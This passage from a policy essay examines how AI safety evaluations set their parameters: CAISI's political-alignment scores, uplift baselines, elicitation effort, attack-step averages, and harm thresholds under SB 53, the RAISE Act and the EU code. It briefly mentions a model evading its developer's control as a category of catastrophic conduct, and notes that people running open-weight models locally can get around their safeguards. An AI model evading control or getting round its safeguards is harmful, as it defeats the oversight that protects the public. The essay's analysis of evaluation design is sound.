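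CAISI's scores also depend on which talking points it lists. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* defines a "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of listed talking points that a model agrees with when it answers a question. If the list for a question contains four talking points and the answer repeats one, the model scores 25 per cent on that question. Adding a fifth point that hardly any model would repeat would lower the score to 20 per cent for the same answer. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26 per cent in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. CAISI had expanded its questions and talking points since the DeepSeek report, and it warned readers not to compare the two reports' scores.

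The American baseline is not neutral either. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that researchers found that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, leaned further towards Beijing's positions when people questioned them in Chinese instead of English, and that training data includes Chinese state media. If the American models repeat 2 per cent of Chinese state narratives and a Chinese model repeats 8 per cent, the Chinese model scores four times as bad. If the American figure rises to 4 per cent, the ratio falls to two, even though the Chinese model has not improved. A model that repeated only American propaganda would score zero, because the measure counts only Chinese state narratives.

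CAISI later became less open about these results. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick in August 2026 about reports that CAISI had stopped publishing them. He also asked why officials had removed information about testing agreements with companies and blocked some assessments. The White House removed one CAISI director after four days, and his successor resigned after three months. Nobody explained publicly whether CAISI had stopped running the political tests or only stopped publishing the results.

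The published evaluations compared countries' technical abilities. For example, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put the model about eight months behind the frontier. That figure is useful to a government that sees AI as a race, but it doesn't measure how much harm the model could do.

### Federal rules on "unbiased" AI

The federal government applies another political test when it buys AI. An executive order of 23 July 2025 requires language models bought by federal agencies to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma developers must not build in. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into their contracts and ask vendors for documents such as usage policies and model descriptions.

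It is sensible to want neutrality from a system that drafts government letters. But the order sets no numerical test for it, so an agency has to judge whether an answer about, say, the history of housing discrimination reports facts or promotes a doctrine. The order also singles out one side's ideas as its main example. It makes a value choice openly, so critics can dispute it, but it leaves the hard cases to procurement officials and vendors, whose decisions are less likely to attract attention.

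### Added capability depends on the comparison

An evaluator that drops bias and free speech still faces questions that aren't purely technical. Almost everyone agrees that AI shouldn't help terrorists make weapons, but testers still have to decide how much help is too much. They often measure "uplift", which is how much better people can do something with a model than without it. On 24 November 2026, NIST opened a draft on such tests, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, for comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for superintelligence, the term that President Trump ordered agencies in September to use instead of AI, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name*. CAISI is now called CAISSI as a result.

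Uplift depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. In an imaginary experiment, 24 per cent of novices complete a difficult laboratory task with the help of a new model.

| What the comparison group may use | Share who succeed | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Printed textbooks | 5% | 19 points |
| Internet search without AI | 15% | 9 points |
| Internet search and last year's model | 20% | 4 points |

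If the limit is 10 points, the new model exceeds it only under the first comparison. The last comparison is fair to a developer because it doesn't blame them for what rivals have already released. However, five successive models could each add 4 points and pass, even though together they would add 20. The choice of participants also matters, because a model that helps novices a great deal may barely help experts.

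### Effort and success rates

Testers also decide how hard to try to get the dangerous behaviour out of a model, which specialists call elicitation. They can give it better tools, more time to reason or more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 40 per cent over ten attempts and 92 per cent over fifty. The fifty-attempt figure better represents a hacker who can retry easily, while someone handling a scarce, lethal substance may get only one attempt.

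A test that leaves a model's safeguards in place can also understate the danger. In its full assessment of GLM-5.2, NIST notes that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, even if the safeguards resist ordinary tricks well. GLM-5.2 also blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American reference models, but that comparison doesn't establish how many a safe model should block.

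An average score can also hide how often a model completes an attack. NIST reports that in the joint British and American test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. An average of 17 could mean that every attempt stopped about halfway, or that half the attempts reached step 2 and the other half took over the whole network. A model with the second pattern would be much more useful to a criminal. A company defending its network would probably care most about the share of complete attacks, while a researcher tracking progress might prefer the average because it shows improvement before any attack succeeds.

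### How much harm is catastrophic

Lawmakers have set some of the harm thresholds themselves.

| Law or code | Harm that counts |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025 | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage |
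| The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 | No number; the main risks are weapons, loss of control, cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation |

SB 53 also requires the incident to involve particular conduct, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyber-attack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. Four separate attacks that each killed 20 people would not meet the threshold, though one that killed 51 would. The single-incident rule makes sense for a law about catastrophes, but it favours protection against rare disasters over frequent smaller ones.

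California also chose a baseline in SB 53, which disregards information a model gives out if people can find it in a similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. In the laboratory example, this points towards comparing the model with internet search rather than with last year's model. Developers can't excuse a new model simply because an older one revealed the same thing.

The EU code covers manipulation, such as using AI to distort people's beliefs or decisions on a large scale, which SB 53 doesn't list. It also requires companies to consider risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. An American developer that signs the code may therefore have to examine political effects that the British institute places outside its focus. Because the code sets no numerical threshold for harm, it can cover harms that nobody can count in deaths or dollars, but each company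 has to work out how to test for them.

### Who sets the parameters

Most of the practical settings still belong to developers and evaluators, even where a law defines the harm.

| Parameter | Who sets it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm under SB 53 | California's legislature | The full definition |
| Capability thresholds under SB 53 | Each large developer | The developer's published framework, with redactions for reasons such as trade secrets |
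| Acceptable risk under the EU code | Each company, subject to review by the EU's AI Office | A summary, where the company must publish one |
| Baseline, effort and success measure in CAISI's tests | CAISI | The methods described in the reports it releases |
| Federal testing of new models | The US government, in a voluntary framework | Not the framework itself |

SB 53 comes closest to making the choice public. The legislature debated how many deaths the threshold should be, and large developers must publish how they decide that a model is dangerous enough to need more protection. But the law lets each developer choose this capability threshold, so two companies could treat the same test result differently.

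The federal framework is the least visible. The White House finalised it in August 2026 but had not released it by the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over the secrecy. Also in September, the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, cut warnings about political interference from its scientific integrity policy, according to McKenzie (2026) in *Science Agencies Pull ‘Political Interference’ Protections From Scientific Integrity Policies*. The cut gives outsiders another reason to want to see how the government makes its decisions, though it doesn't prove that anyone has altered a test result.

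Some secrecy is necessary because a detailed test of whether a model can help make a nerve agent could help someone make one. A government can keep the questions secret and still disclose that it compared the model with internet search, allowed fifty attempts and counted only complete successes. Developers could perhaps use those details to prepare for the test, but people outside the government could judge whether it was strict enough.
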